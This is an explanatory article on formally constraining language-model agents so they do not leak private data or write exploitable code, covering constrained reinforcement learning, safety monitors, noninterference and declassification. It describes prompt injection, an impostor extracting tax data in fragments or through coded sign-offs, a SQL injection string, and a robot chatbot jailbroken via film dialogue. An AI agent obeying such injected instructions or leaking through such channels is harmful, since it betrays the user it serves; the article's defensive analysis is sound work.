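# Constraints on language-model agents: preventing leaks of privileged information and insecure code

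## What does it mean to constrain a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task step by step. At each step, the model reads messages and the results of its earlier actions, then chooses a reply or a call to an outside tool, until the task ends. Such agents now answer customers, manage mailboxes and write software. A constraint on an agent is a condition the agent must satisfy, however large the reward for breaking it. Two constraints come up wherever agents do office work or programming. An agent with access to private information must not pass it to the wrong person, and an agent that writes software must not produce code that an attacker can exploit.

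Concern about the security of language models predates most agents. In April 2023, when the best-known models did little more than generate text, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) listed leaks of private information and help for scammers among their likely misuses. Many of the formal tools for constraining agents are older still, and come from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines within measured limits, from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and from computer security.

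### The agent loop

A runtime is ordinary software that passes information between the model and its tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes one step of the loop they form. The runtime gathers everything the model may see at step *t*: the user's instructions, the model's earlier replies and actions, the results that tools returned, and a description of the available tools. It formats all this as one input, and the model responds with text, which the runtime interprets as a candidate action, either a tool call or a final answer. If it is a tool call, the tool runs, which may have outside effects such as sending a message or changing a file, and the result joins the history that the model reads at step *t* + 1. A trajectory is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does in one task.

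An agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks its next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a mapping from the history so far to a probability distribution over actions. The agent may therefore refuse a suspicious message on one run and comply with the same message on the next. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits the policy into the model and a scaffold, which is the software that governs prompts, memory and the routing of tool calls. It counts the tools as part of the environment. An engineer who wants to rule out an action can therefore retrain the model, alter the scaffold, or change the tool so that the action is no longer available.

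No agent sees the whole state of the world. *ProgAgent* (2026) divides the state into an environment, which holds databases, files and tools, and the agent's own history of instructions and observations. This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means the agent can act only on what it has read.

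### An impostor and a customer lookup

Suppose a client has given an assistant access to a mailbox and some bank accounts, with tools to search mail, read statements and send messages. The client has an accountant and has asked the assistant to help with the taxes. An impostor claiming to be the accountant writes that a filing is due on Friday and that last year's tax return and the account numbers are still missing. The assistant finds the return in the mailbox and must send it, refuse, or check with the client. The sender's true identity is part of the state that the assistant cannot observe. A ban on sending the return to anyone would keep it from the impostor, but also from the real accountant, who needs it.

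A developer asks a coding agent for a customer lookup endpoint, an address in a web service that takes a customer's name and returns the matching record. The agent reads the existing files, writes a function, runs the tests and reports that it has finished. The function queries the database in SQL, the standard language for such requests. The shortest way to write the query is to paste the name between the quotation marks of `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`. This works with ordinary names, but a visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. If the function instead passes the name separately, as a parameter, the database does not treat it as part of the command. A test that looks up one customer passes with either version, so it does not reveal the flaw.

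Programmers call this attack SQL injection. Prompt injection is a similar attack that uses instructions hidden in material an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its user. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* traces both to the mixing of data with commands, and gives the telephone network as an earlier example. People could control the network by whistling into the receiver until AT&T moved the control signals to a separate channel. The impostor may need only a plain lie, but a more technical impostor might use prompt injection, attaching a document that contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to forward all statements to a new address.

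### Rewarding and constraining

In reinforcement learning, the usual way to get good behaviour is to reward it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) describes the process: an engineer characterises the behaviour, writes a reward function whose best policy shows that behaviour, trains an agent on it, and checks the result. Usually the check fails, and the engineer has to rewrite the reward and train again.

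It is hard to choose a penalty that enforces a prohibition. Suppose the assistant earns 10 points for each request it settles and loses 5 for each leak. A leak that settles a request then brings a net gain of 5, so training will favour it. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, a request that carries even a 1% risk of a leak is worth nothing on average, and the assistant does as well by ignoring the request. A penalty between the two may give tolerable behaviour, but nobody can work it out from the instruction "do not leak the client's details". Roy and colleagues propose writing such wishes as separate limits and letting the training procedure find the penalty weights, using Lagrangian methods.

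The standard form for a problem with separate limits is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It has a reward *r* and, apart from it, a cost *c*:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total cost stays within the budget *d*. The table shows what the symbols mean for the assistant and for a robot arm that plays air hockey.

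| Symbol | Meaning | Robot arm | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | state | positions and speeds of joints and puck | mailbox, accounts, conversation, true identity of the writer |
| *a* | action | desired speed of each joint | a reply or a tool call |
| *r* | reward | points for a fast puck and for goals | points for settling the client's request |
| *c* | cost | how far the arm has passed a limit | 1 for each disclosure to the wrong person, otherwise 0 |
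| *d* | budget | total overshoot allowed per attempt | 0.01 allows one disclosure per hundred tasks on average |
| γ | discount, at most 1 | slightly below 1, so that early goals count more | 1 for the cost, since a late leak is as bad as an early one |
| τ | trajectory | one attempt at a shot | one task from first message to last |

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies a CMDP to a language model that serves customers. The state is the dialogue so far, the action consists of the model's reasoning, reply and decision, and the cost depends on the decision. This suits limits on spending. It would suit the impostor case less well, because an assistant can decide to refuse and still mention the account number in its reply, so the cost there must also depend on the reply's wording.

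### The arm and its margin

The arm in the table is a Kuka iiwa with seven joints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) trains it to shoot a puck into a goal while obeying 21 limits. Fourteen keep the joints within their ranges, two bound the height of the end-effector (the arm's tip, which holds the mallet), three keep the tip away from the edges of the playing surface, and two keep other parts of the arm clear of that surface. Each limit has the form *k*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *k*(*s*) is computed from measurable quantities.

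The method adds a slack variable μ to each limit, representing the room that remains, so that *k*(*s*) + μ = 0. It then uses a model of the arm to work out which motions keep the equation true, and the learner chooses only among those. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the method's developers, compares this to a point that stays on the surface of a sphere because its velocity is always tangent to the sphere.

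The remaining room is useful in other methods too. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents and calls it the failure margin. This is the signed distance from the current state to the set of states that count as failure. If the tip must stay at least 1 cm above the table, the margin is 3 cm at a height of 4 cm, zero at 1 cm, and −0.5 cm at 0.5 cm. If there is also a ceiling at 6 cm, the margin at 4 cm is 2 cm, because the upper limit is nearer.

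A margin carries more information than a cost. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost on this kind of task as max(*k*(*s*), 0), which is zero at 4 cm and still zero at 1.1 cm. The margin shrinks throughout the descent, so it gives warning before a violation. The Kuka's policy issues 50 commands a second. If the tip is sinking at half a metre per second, it moves 1 cm per command, so a margin of 3 cm leaves three commands in which to brake. Safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace those that would lead to a violation, depend on this kind of warning.

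Some constraints allow no deviation. In the version of the task in *Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the tip has to stay exactly at table height, so the margin can never be positive. Three methods that worked without a model of the robot were allowed a band of 2 cm either way, but even then none of them learned the task well.

Pandya and colleagues give the example of a language-model shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. With $2,600 in the account and costs of $2,000, the margin is $600. They insist on measuring failure by outcomes rather than by the text the model produces. That is easy with a bank balance, but it is far less clear how to measure how close a draft e-mail to a supposed accountant is to a leak.

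### On average, per trajectory, at every step

The budget in a CMDP restrains an average, which is weaker than most people mean by a rule. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and three of them mark out the range. A constraint can hold on average, as J_C(π) ≤ *d*. It can hold with high probability per trajectory:

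$$P_\pi\big(\text{some } s_t \text{ in the trajectory is unsafe}\big) \le \delta.$$

A constraint can also apply at every step, requiring *c*(*s_t*, *a_t*) to stay under its threshold at each *t* with probability 1. Liu and colleagues use this form for the arm.

The differences are large in practice. Suppose a CMDP limits the expected number of confidential records an assistant discloses to 0.5 per conversation. An assistant that discloses one record in every second conversation satisfies this limit, and so does one that discloses 500 records in one conversation out of a thousand, because both average exactly 0.5. If the rule is instead that at most 1% of conversations may contain any disclosure, the second assistant passes and the first fails by a wide margin. Both fail a rule that forbids disclosure at every step. Task length also matters, since an agent with an independent 0.1% chance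 of a violation at each step has about a 5% chance of at least one violation over fifty steps.

*Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) objects that limiting expected cost only indirectly controls the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues discuss an inequality that partly answers this objection. The probability that a trajectory contains any unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of unsafe states in it, so a budget of 0.01 on that number keeps the probability at or below 1%. But this budget can be stricter than necessary. If an assistant leaks in twenty successive messages once an impostor fools it, the budget allows the impostor to succeed only once in 2,000 attempts, which is twenty times stricter than the 1% limit. At a budget of exactly zero, the distinctions disappear, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only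 if it is practically always zero.

Zero violations are hard to achieve through training alone. Magliano and colleagues observe that methods built on a cost budget guarantee safety only probabilistically, and only once learning has converged, whereas control methods can guarantee it at each step but need an accurate model or hand-made functions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes CMDP limits as soft constraints. A language model draws each reply from a probability distribution, which generally leaves some chance of a forbidden reply. Designers therefore often use a mechanism outside the learner to enforce constraints that must hold at every step, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes.

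Even in simulation, with an accurate model, Liu and colleagues' robot arm violated its constraints in 0.1% of training episodes, which they attribute mainly to the low command rate and errors in following commands. On the real robot, the share of successful shots rose from 12% to 71% over 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours of practice, while the largest violation in their evaluations stayed close to zero. An agent that is safe at each step can still become unsafe in the long run. In the AIhub account's example, prey dodges each predator individually until the group surrounds it. An impostor can exploit the same weakness by asking for one harmless-looking detail per message.

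How strong a constraint should be depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, and accepts soft ones where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover. By that standard, the tax return calls for a hard limit, since nobody can get it back from the impostor. The lookup function could call for either, because a flaw in it is recoverable while the function awaits review but may not be once it serves the public.

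### Stating, enforcing and showing

Constraining an agent means stating the constraint exactly enough for a machine or a second person to check, enforcing it while the agent works, and showing that it holds. These three tasks are easy to confuse. *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), a Microsoft document, separates them by design. Written requirements come first, a checker then tries to prove that a piece of code satisfies them, and the code runs only if the proof succeeds. The document also acknowledges that notions such as correctness or user satisfaction have no algorithmic definition, so the checker cannot prove that code meets them.

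For the arm, each limit takes one line to state, the restriction to tangent motions enforces it, and the evidence is a theorem about an idealised robot and a count of violations on simulated and real ones. For the lookup function, the constraint might be that nothing a visitor types can change the structure of the query. A database library that accepts names only as parameters would enforce it, and an analysis of the program or a determined attempt to break it would provide the evidence. The assistant's constraint is harder to state because it has to specify who may receive the tax return and for what purpose. A mail tool that sends documents only to addresses in the client's contact list would fully enforce one version of it, but would still send the return to an impostor who had gained access to the accountant's mailbox.

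## Why are these constraints harder to write down than a robot arm's limits?

The contact-list rule is about addresses, but the client cares about people. A robot arm's limits seldom leave such a gap between what the rule covers and what matters. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, the reference for a seven-joint research arm, limits the first joint's angle to between −2.9007 and 2.9007 radians and its speed to below 2.62 radians per second. The controller compares commands with these numbers and aborts the motion as soon as a command violates a limit.

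Even a limit that changes with the arm's position fits on one line. Near the end of its range a joint must move slowly enough to brake in time. For the first joint, at angle *q* and turning towards the upper end, the highest permitted speed is

$$\dot q_{\max}(q) = \min\Big(2.62,\ \max\big(0,\ -0.6599 + \sqrt{12\,(2.9007 - q)}\big)\Big).$$

This gives the full 2.62 in the middle of the range, about 0.44 at 2.8 radians, and zero over the last 0.036 radians. Two engineers who apply it to the same arm will get the same answer, but no one can guarantee that two people would agree on how to apply "do not give the client's details to the wrong person".

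### Meaning and missing facts

An agent can disclose a secret even when every tool call looks valid. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but reveals the appointment in its e-mail to the user's colleagues. No attacker is involved. A list of forbidden words would not capture the mistake, because the same words would be appropriate in a message to the clinic.

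Doshi and colleagues start from an ordinary-language requirement that notification e-mails leave out private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorises it. Their checkable version labels all details of an event as private from people who do not attend it, gives the same label to anything derived from those details, and requires each e-mail to exclude whatever is private from its recipient. A program can check this, provided the labels are right. But this version is stricter than the original requirement. Read literally, it excludes even the new time of the meeting, because the agent derived that from the time of the appointment.

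In the impostor case, the assistant also doesn't know who is writing. But even people who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether an agent kept a rule. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, put GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in charge of an imaginary lift. Its rules were Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. When the model learned of a lockdown during an epidemic, it locked a couple in the lift to protect them. Later it released them under the same rules, reasoning that confinement now risked more harm than good. On 5,000 scenarios from a collection of chatbot conversations, He and colleagues found that rewriting ambiguous rules, or prescribing how to interpret them, made a panel of interpreters more consistent. That helps an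 engineer who needs a stable test, although a panel can agree on the wrong reading.

The customer lookup function has no hidden state of this sort, since its code can be read, but its specification may omit a requirement. If only staff may look up customers and the developer never said so, the function can pass names safely as parameters and still return any record to any visitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes that enforcement at run time cannot recover a condition that the written rule omits. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail agent that must answer messages from a certain sender. The agent satisfies this specification even if it reads the message, leaks a password and then answers. A rule that permitted only reading and replying would catch this leak, but it would miss a password placed inside the reply.

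### No agreed distance, no bounded opponent

A robot arm's failure margin comes from geometry, but text has no agreed equivalent. "I can confirm that the client owes tax" and "I can't confirm that the client owes tax" differ by two characters, yet only the first discloses the debt. A paraphrase or an encoded copy may share almost no characters with the original and still disclose everything in it. In code, a few keystrokes separate a lookup function that pastes a name into the query from one that passes it as a parameter, and no version in between is "nearly injectable" in the way that an arm's mallet can be nearly touching the table.

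Control engineers plan for an opponent of limited strength. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, simulates a small car that drives among obstacles at 0.3 metres per second while a disturbance pushes it at up to 0.03 metres per second. The calculation assumes the push is always in the worst direction. In a control interval of 0.2 seconds, the car drives 6 centimetres and the disturbance moves it by at most 6 millimetres. Borquez can therefore compute every state the car might reach before the next command and have the filter take over in time.

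An impostor has no such bound and can send any message, including one written after studying how the assistant answered the last. Doshi and colleagues point out that a persistent attacker may need only one success. Small risks add up over attempts as they do over steps, so a filter that stops each attempt with 99% probability will probably fail at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker who learns from failures should have a higher chance of success.

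However, a precise rule can sometimes cover unlimited input. A visitor to the lookup service can type any string, but the rule that no string may change the structure of the query is precise, and parameterized queries enforce it for every string. The impostor is harder to guard against because nobody has stated as precisely what all the dangerous messages have in common.

### Refusal has a cost

A robot arm that detects a broken limit can usually stop, but an assistant can cause harm by stopping. If the request really came from the accountant, the client misses Friday's filing. A developer whose coding agent refuses to write the lookup function may write an insecure version by hand, with the name pasted into the query. For this reason, Doshi and colleagues' calendar agent must also promptly tell the other attendees about every change, so silence would be a violation too.

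Stopping is not always safe for machines either. Pandya and colleagues mention an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle at high speed. Heavy penalties can also lead a learning agent to stop acting. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues mention agents that refuse to move at all.

### When one trajectory is not enough

Some constraints are hard to write down because of their logical form as well as what they refer to. An agent can break them without any single trajectory showing the violation.

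A safety property, in the sense computer scientists give the term, is a rule that one bad trajectory refutes. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, use the example of a system that may not write to the network after it has read a file. The violation shows within a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Formally, let *P* be the set of permitted trajectories, and let *m* ≤ *t* mean that *m* is a beginning of *t*. Then *P* is a safety property if every trajectory outside it has a finite beginning *m* that no continuation can repair:

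$$t \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, m \le t \ \text{ such that }\ t' \notin P \ \text{ for every } t' \text{ that begins with } m.$$

The arm's joint limits have this form, and so does a ban on payments above $500.

A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set *T* of trajectories that a system can produce. A system satisfies an ordinary property if *T* ⊆ *P*, where *P* is the set of acceptable trajectories, so an inspector can check one trajectory at a time. It satisfies a hyperproperty **H**, which is a collection of acceptable sets of trajectories, if *T* ∈ **H**. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a mean response time of at most one second over all executions. A single slow response does not show that the system violates this limit, because the other responses may be fast enough to bring the mean down. The cost budget of a CMDP also limits an average over trajectories, so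 robotics has constraints of this kind too.

Confidentiality is the important case. Suppose two mailboxes are identical except that one holds a notice of unpaid tax. The impostor asks whether anything is outstanding, and two assistants reply as follows.

| | Mailbox with the notice | Mailbox without the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | "I will have to check with the client." | "I will have to check with the client." |
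| Assistant B | "I will have to check with the client." | "No, everything is in order." |

When the notice is in the mailbox, the two assistants produce identical transcripts. Assistant A reveals nothing, because it gives the same answer whether or not the notice is there. Assistant B answers differently when the notice is absent, so its transcript reveals the debt to anyone who knows how it usually answers. An inspector who has only that one transcript cannot tell which assistant produced it. Running each assistant on both mailboxes shows which one leaks the debt.

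Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with the choice among the three left open. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the first two options are removed, the system always outputs the secret and breaks the rule, even though each of its trajectories was already a trajectory of the original. Removing behaviour can therefore break this rule, although it can never break a safety property. An engineer who narrows the range of an assistant's answers may create a leak.

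Two trajectories are enough to expose Assistant B if its replies are fixed, but detecting violations of other rules takes more. Clarkson and Schneider consider a secret split into *k* shares, where the system must never give out all *k* across its executions. An impostor would defeat the same kind of rule by collecting an account number a few digits at a time in separate conversations, none of which would contain the whole number.

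Recent work on agents builds on such comparisons. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a leak by comparing a pair of runs. *PACE* (2026) compares everything that leaves the agent, byte for byte, so the comparison covers encoded copies, paraphrases and scattered fragments without a separate definition of a leak. Its standard is a probabilistic form of noninterference, the requirement that secrets have no effect on what outsiders observe. The standard has to be probabilistic because a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so a single difference proves little.

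Many real leaks are less subtle. If a reply contains the client's full account number, that one transcript is enough to show the leak, and a simple search will find the number.

### What a monitor can enforce

A running assistant has one mailbox, and a monitor watching it sees one trajectory. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows what such a monitor can enforce. The monitor observes the steps of a running system and stops the system before a forbidden step. It cannot observe what the system would have done with other data, so it must evaluate each execution by itself. It cannot allow a bad beginning on the chance that later steps will make it acceptable, since the execution might end there. It must also reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Only safety properties meet all these conditions, so no such monitor can exactly enforce the rule that information must not flow.

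A monitor can enforce a stricter rule. Schneider describes one with two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, in which it permits no sending. For the mailbox, this would mean no outgoing messages once the assistant has opened the tax folder. That would stop Assistant B from revealing the debt in a reply, but it would also stop the real accountant from receiving the return. Schneider accepts that a stricter rule may forbid harmless executions, and notes that the strictest rule forbids every execution.

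Even the two-state monitor depends on how "send" is defined. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system, and that the definition has to include them all. An assistant might send data through a calendar invitation, a shared document or the wording of a web search.

The same analysis shows why it is easier to enforce a rule against disclosure than a requirement to help. An agent that does nothing discloses nothing. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer could always still come. It becomes one if it includes a deadline, since a missed deadline is a definite failure. But a monitor that can only halt the agent still cannot ensure that the accountant has the return by Friday, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is halted. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's result by distinguishing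 the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Monitors that can insert actions can enforce some rules beyond safety properties, though they too observe only one execution at a time.

Schneider's limit does not apply to tools that analyse a program before it runs, since these can reason about all its executions at once. The lookup function can be analysed this way, although by Rice's theorem no method can decide every question of this kind for every program. The assistant is less suited to such analysis, because, as *PACE* notes, analysing the code in a tool or skill may not capture which inputs the agent will choose to give it.

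### Contextual rules for robots, simple rules for assistants

The arm's limits have so far looked easier to write down, partly because air hockey is a well-defined task. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the engineer George Pappas says that a robot may pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The two movements may be nearly the same. People also try to trick robots that take instructions through a language model. In one case, instructions phrased as film dialogue got a robot's chatbot to deliver an explosive device. Some robots face disturbances that are harder to define than the one acting on Borquez's car. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a controller against a learned adversary because the physics and the disturbances are difficult to specify.

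*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for contextual rules, such as one that lets a robot arm carry a dry sponge, but not a cup of water, over a laptop. A language model lists the unsafe combinations of objects and positions, software turns "above the laptop" into a region of space, and an ordinary safety filter keeps the arm out of it. In a scene with books, an arm using a filter based only on shapes and collisions was in violation about 65% of the time while holding the cup and never while holding the sponge. With the full filter, there were no violations with either object.

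That zero is the number of violations of the constraints the language model supplied, so it does not show that they were the right ones. In a separate test against more than 50 constraints known to be correct, GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. The rest would have restricted the arm for no reason. The difficult step was deciding which region to draw, because once it was drawn, the arm had its usual distance to failure.

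Assistants, for their part, have plenty of simple rules. "Never call the payment tool above $500" concerns a number in the call, with a margin in dollars. A total budget needs only a running sum, which catches the case Barke and Murali describe, of purchases that are each valid but together cost too much. Nor is ordinary language an obstacle in itself. Yang and colleagues' agents move on a grid, where "do not visit the lava before visiting the water" has an exact translation:

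$$\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in \text{lava}]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,s_{t'} \notin \text{water for all } t' < t\,] = 0.$$

It works because nobody disputes which squares are lava.

Language models can now do much of this translation. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 turned 607 written rules for agents into rules that an operating system can apply. All of them compiled, in 34 minutes and for about three cents each. However, the researchers had selected rules that an operating system could enforce, and a rule can compile even if its meaning differs from the source text. *NOMOS* (2026), which covers rules such as sending money only to known counterparties, concludes that rules extracted by a language model are not safe to enforce mechanically as they stand. Most of the defects it reports fall into a few recurring types that a simple program can detect. For the general case, *Agent Security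 is a Systems Problem* (2026) requires the text and the formal rule to give the same decision in every possible situation, but adds that nobody can check this directly because the text is ambiguous.

The line therefore runs between kinds of constraint, and robots and language models both have constraints on each side of it.

| Constraint | What decides it | Distance to failure | What refutes it |
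|---|---|---|---|
| First joint stays within ±2.9007 radians | a measured angle | radians left | one trajectory |
| No cup of water over a laptop | recognising the cup and the laptop | centimetres, once the region is drawn | one trajectory |
| No payment above $500 | an amount in the tool call | dollars left | one trajectory |
| No visitor's text changes the query | the structure of the query | none agreed | one run of the function |
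| Tax return goes only to the accountant | the recipient's true identity | none agreed | one trajectory, if it records who the recipient was |
| Replies do not depend on the tax notice | a comparison of replies | none agreed | at least two trajectories |

Barke and Murali think that not all harms can be formally specified. For example, a rule might ban graphic images, but what counts as graphic depends on the culture. They see the same problem in a rule for self-driving cars that mentions a "busy intersection", because "busy" means something different at rush hour than at two in the morning. They know of no general framework for reasoning with such terms when a fallible model has to judge whether they apply. However, they think it may be possible to specify privacy formally.

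## How can "do not leak this" be given an exact meaning?

Security researchers have proposed exact definitions of a leak since the early 1980s, and the definitions conflict. The impostor who writes as the client's accountant is a good test of them. A usable definition has to forbid sending the tax return and account numbers to the impostor but allow sending them to the real accountant. It should also cover replies that reveal a secret without stating it.

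### Outsiders see the same thing whatever the secret is

The strictest definition is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user an output. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, view_u(*w*) what user *u* sees after it, and P_G(*w*) the same sequence with every command from the group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *G′* if

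$$\mathrm{view}_u(w)=\mathrm{view}_u(P_G(w))\quad\text{for every } w \text{ and every } u\in G'.$$

Suppose *G* is the tax office, whose only command delivers a notice of unpaid tax to the client's mailbox, and *G′* is the impostor. Deleting that command must not change anything the impostor sees. Assistant A passes because its answer is the same with or without the notice, while Assistant B fails because its answer changes.

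For an assistant it is easier to compare two mailboxes than two histories. Written with probabilities, because replies vary, the condition is:

$$P(o\mid m_1,x)=P(o\mid m_2,x)\quad\text{for all } m_1,m_2,x,o.$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are any two mailboxes, *x* is what the outsider sends, and *o* is everything the outsider gets back. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a programming language for writing agents. The theorem still allows information to leak through whether a run finishes.

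Keeping the impostor unsure is not enough to prevent a leak. *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, describes a weaker condition under which an outsider can never rule out any possible secret. An assistant that reported the tax notice correctly 99 times in 100 and lied the other time would meet that condition, but an impostor would learn nearly everything from its answer.

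Almost every useful reply breaks the equation. If the real accountant asks whether the return is ready, or whether the client is free on Thursday, any truthful answer depends on the mailbox. The assistant could still say "I will pass your message on". Sabelfeld and Sands note in *Declassification* that noninterference also rejects a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, and every password check, since a failed login shows that the attempted password was wrong.

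A false reply, however, can satisfy the definition. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, certain commands must not affect a user, so that user is always told that a file does not exist, even after those commands have created it. Likewise, an assistant that tells every caller "everything is in order" leaks nothing about the notice, but it misleads the real accountant whenever there is a notice.

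The rule could exempt the accountant and require noninterference only towards everyone else. But it would then put no limit on what the accountant sees, which might include letters from the client's doctor. The exemption also assumes that the system knows who the accountant is, and Goguen and Meseguer say their approach does not address user authentication.

Even so, noninterference has an advantage that many later definitions are meant to keep. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that noninterference specifies a goal but not a mechanism. Access rules, such as a contact list for the mail tool, describe a mechanism, and Rushby warns that a system can follow such rules exactly and still be obviously insecure.

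### Only copying counts

Many security tools apply a looser test called taint tracking. They mark secret data and follow the marks as a program copies the data or computes with it. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, defines what such tools can guarantee. The paper contrasts two ways of leaking a secret *h* into a public variable *l*. The command `l := h + 1` computes *l* from *h*. The command `if h then l := 1 else l := 0` never copies *h*, but *l* still shows which branch the program took, and so whether *h* was zero.

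Explicit secrecy rules out the first command and allows the second. For a simple programming language, the test keeps the assignments and outputs that the program executed in a run and drops the decisions that led to them. For every run, the straight list of commands that remains must satisfy noninterference.

An assistant that pastes the amount of unpaid tax into a reply to the impostor fails this test. Assistant B passes because each of its two replies is a fixed sentence. Garby and colleagues give an example of a leak that also passes, a program that e-mails the word "rich!" to an attacker if the account balance is above a threshold. Schoepe and colleagues explain that tools leave this gap because it is hard to track a program's decisions, and that the gap matters most when the attacker can choose which flow to exploit. An impostor can do this, for instance, by asking the assistant to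 sign off with "Kind regards" if the client owes tax and "Best wishes" if not.

Explicit secrecy can also be too strict. A program might send out the amount owed if that amount is zero, and otherwise send the constant 0. The outsider always receives 0, so noninterference holds, but the program violates explicit secrecy because it copies the secret when the amount is zero. So neither definition implies the other.

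Language models pose a further difficulty because the designer has to decide which part of a system counts as data and which part controls what happens next, and there is no obvious place to draw that line in a model. Every word of a reply is computed from everything the model has read. If all of this computation counts as handling data, almost any reply written after reading the mailbox is a copy, but treating the choice of words as control would allow a paraphrase of the tax notice.

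### Deliberate release

The real accountant needs the tax return, so the definition must allow exceptions. Declassification is a deliberate, controlled release of information that would otherwise stay restricted. Sabelfeld and Sands group the rules for declassification by what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A rule about *what* can be a small change to noninterference. Let *e*(*m*) be the information that the assistant may release from mailbox *m*. In the notation used above, the condition becomes

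$$e(m_1)=e(m_2)\ \Rightarrow\ P(o\mid m_1,x)=P(o\mid m_2,x).$$

If *e* is the answer to "has the client filed last year's return?", the assistant may reveal that answer but must otherwise behave the same whatever the mailbox contains. If *e* is the same for every mailbox, the condition reduces to noninterference, and if *e* is the whole mailbox, the condition protects nothing.

This condition limits which mailboxes an outsider could tell apart, however much effort that would take. With a fixed key, different tax returns have different encrypted copies, so a rule that releases the encrypted copy also permits the assistant to send the return itself. Sabelfeld and Sands find the same problem with scrambled passwords. They also show why a rule about what may be released needs a rule about who controls the release. If a shop may reveal four digits of a card number with each purchase, an attacker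 who chooses the digits can collect the whole number.

One rule about *who* requires that an attacker who interferes with the system learn no more than one who only watches. The impostor's e-mail counts as interference, so an assistant that sends the return because the e-mail asked for it breaks the rule. The assistant also can't rely on the real accountant's e-mail until it has trusted evidence that the request is genuine, such as a confirmation from the client.

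In Rushby's example of a rule about *where*, secret information may reach people with lower clearance only through a trusted component, the downgrader. For the assistant, this component could be a tool that sends approved documents. The assistant's free-text replies would then have to reveal nothing secret. This rule specifies the route but not what the tool should let through. A rule about *when* might allow the return to go out only after the client has confirmed the recipient.

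Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability* calls writing all these rules impractical for large programs, partly because many of the decisions belong to end users, not programmers. For example, the client knows who the accountant is, but an assistant that asks the client to approve every e-mail saves the client little work.

### Counting bits

Another approach permits some leakage and limits the amount. A secret with *N* equally likely values holds log₂ *N* bits, so a four-digit PIN holds log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. If an answer *o* leaves *N_o* of the values possible, it has revealed log₂(*N*/*N_o*) bits. The average over all answers to a question is

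$$\sum_o \frac{N_o}{N}\,\log_2\frac{N}{N_o}.$$

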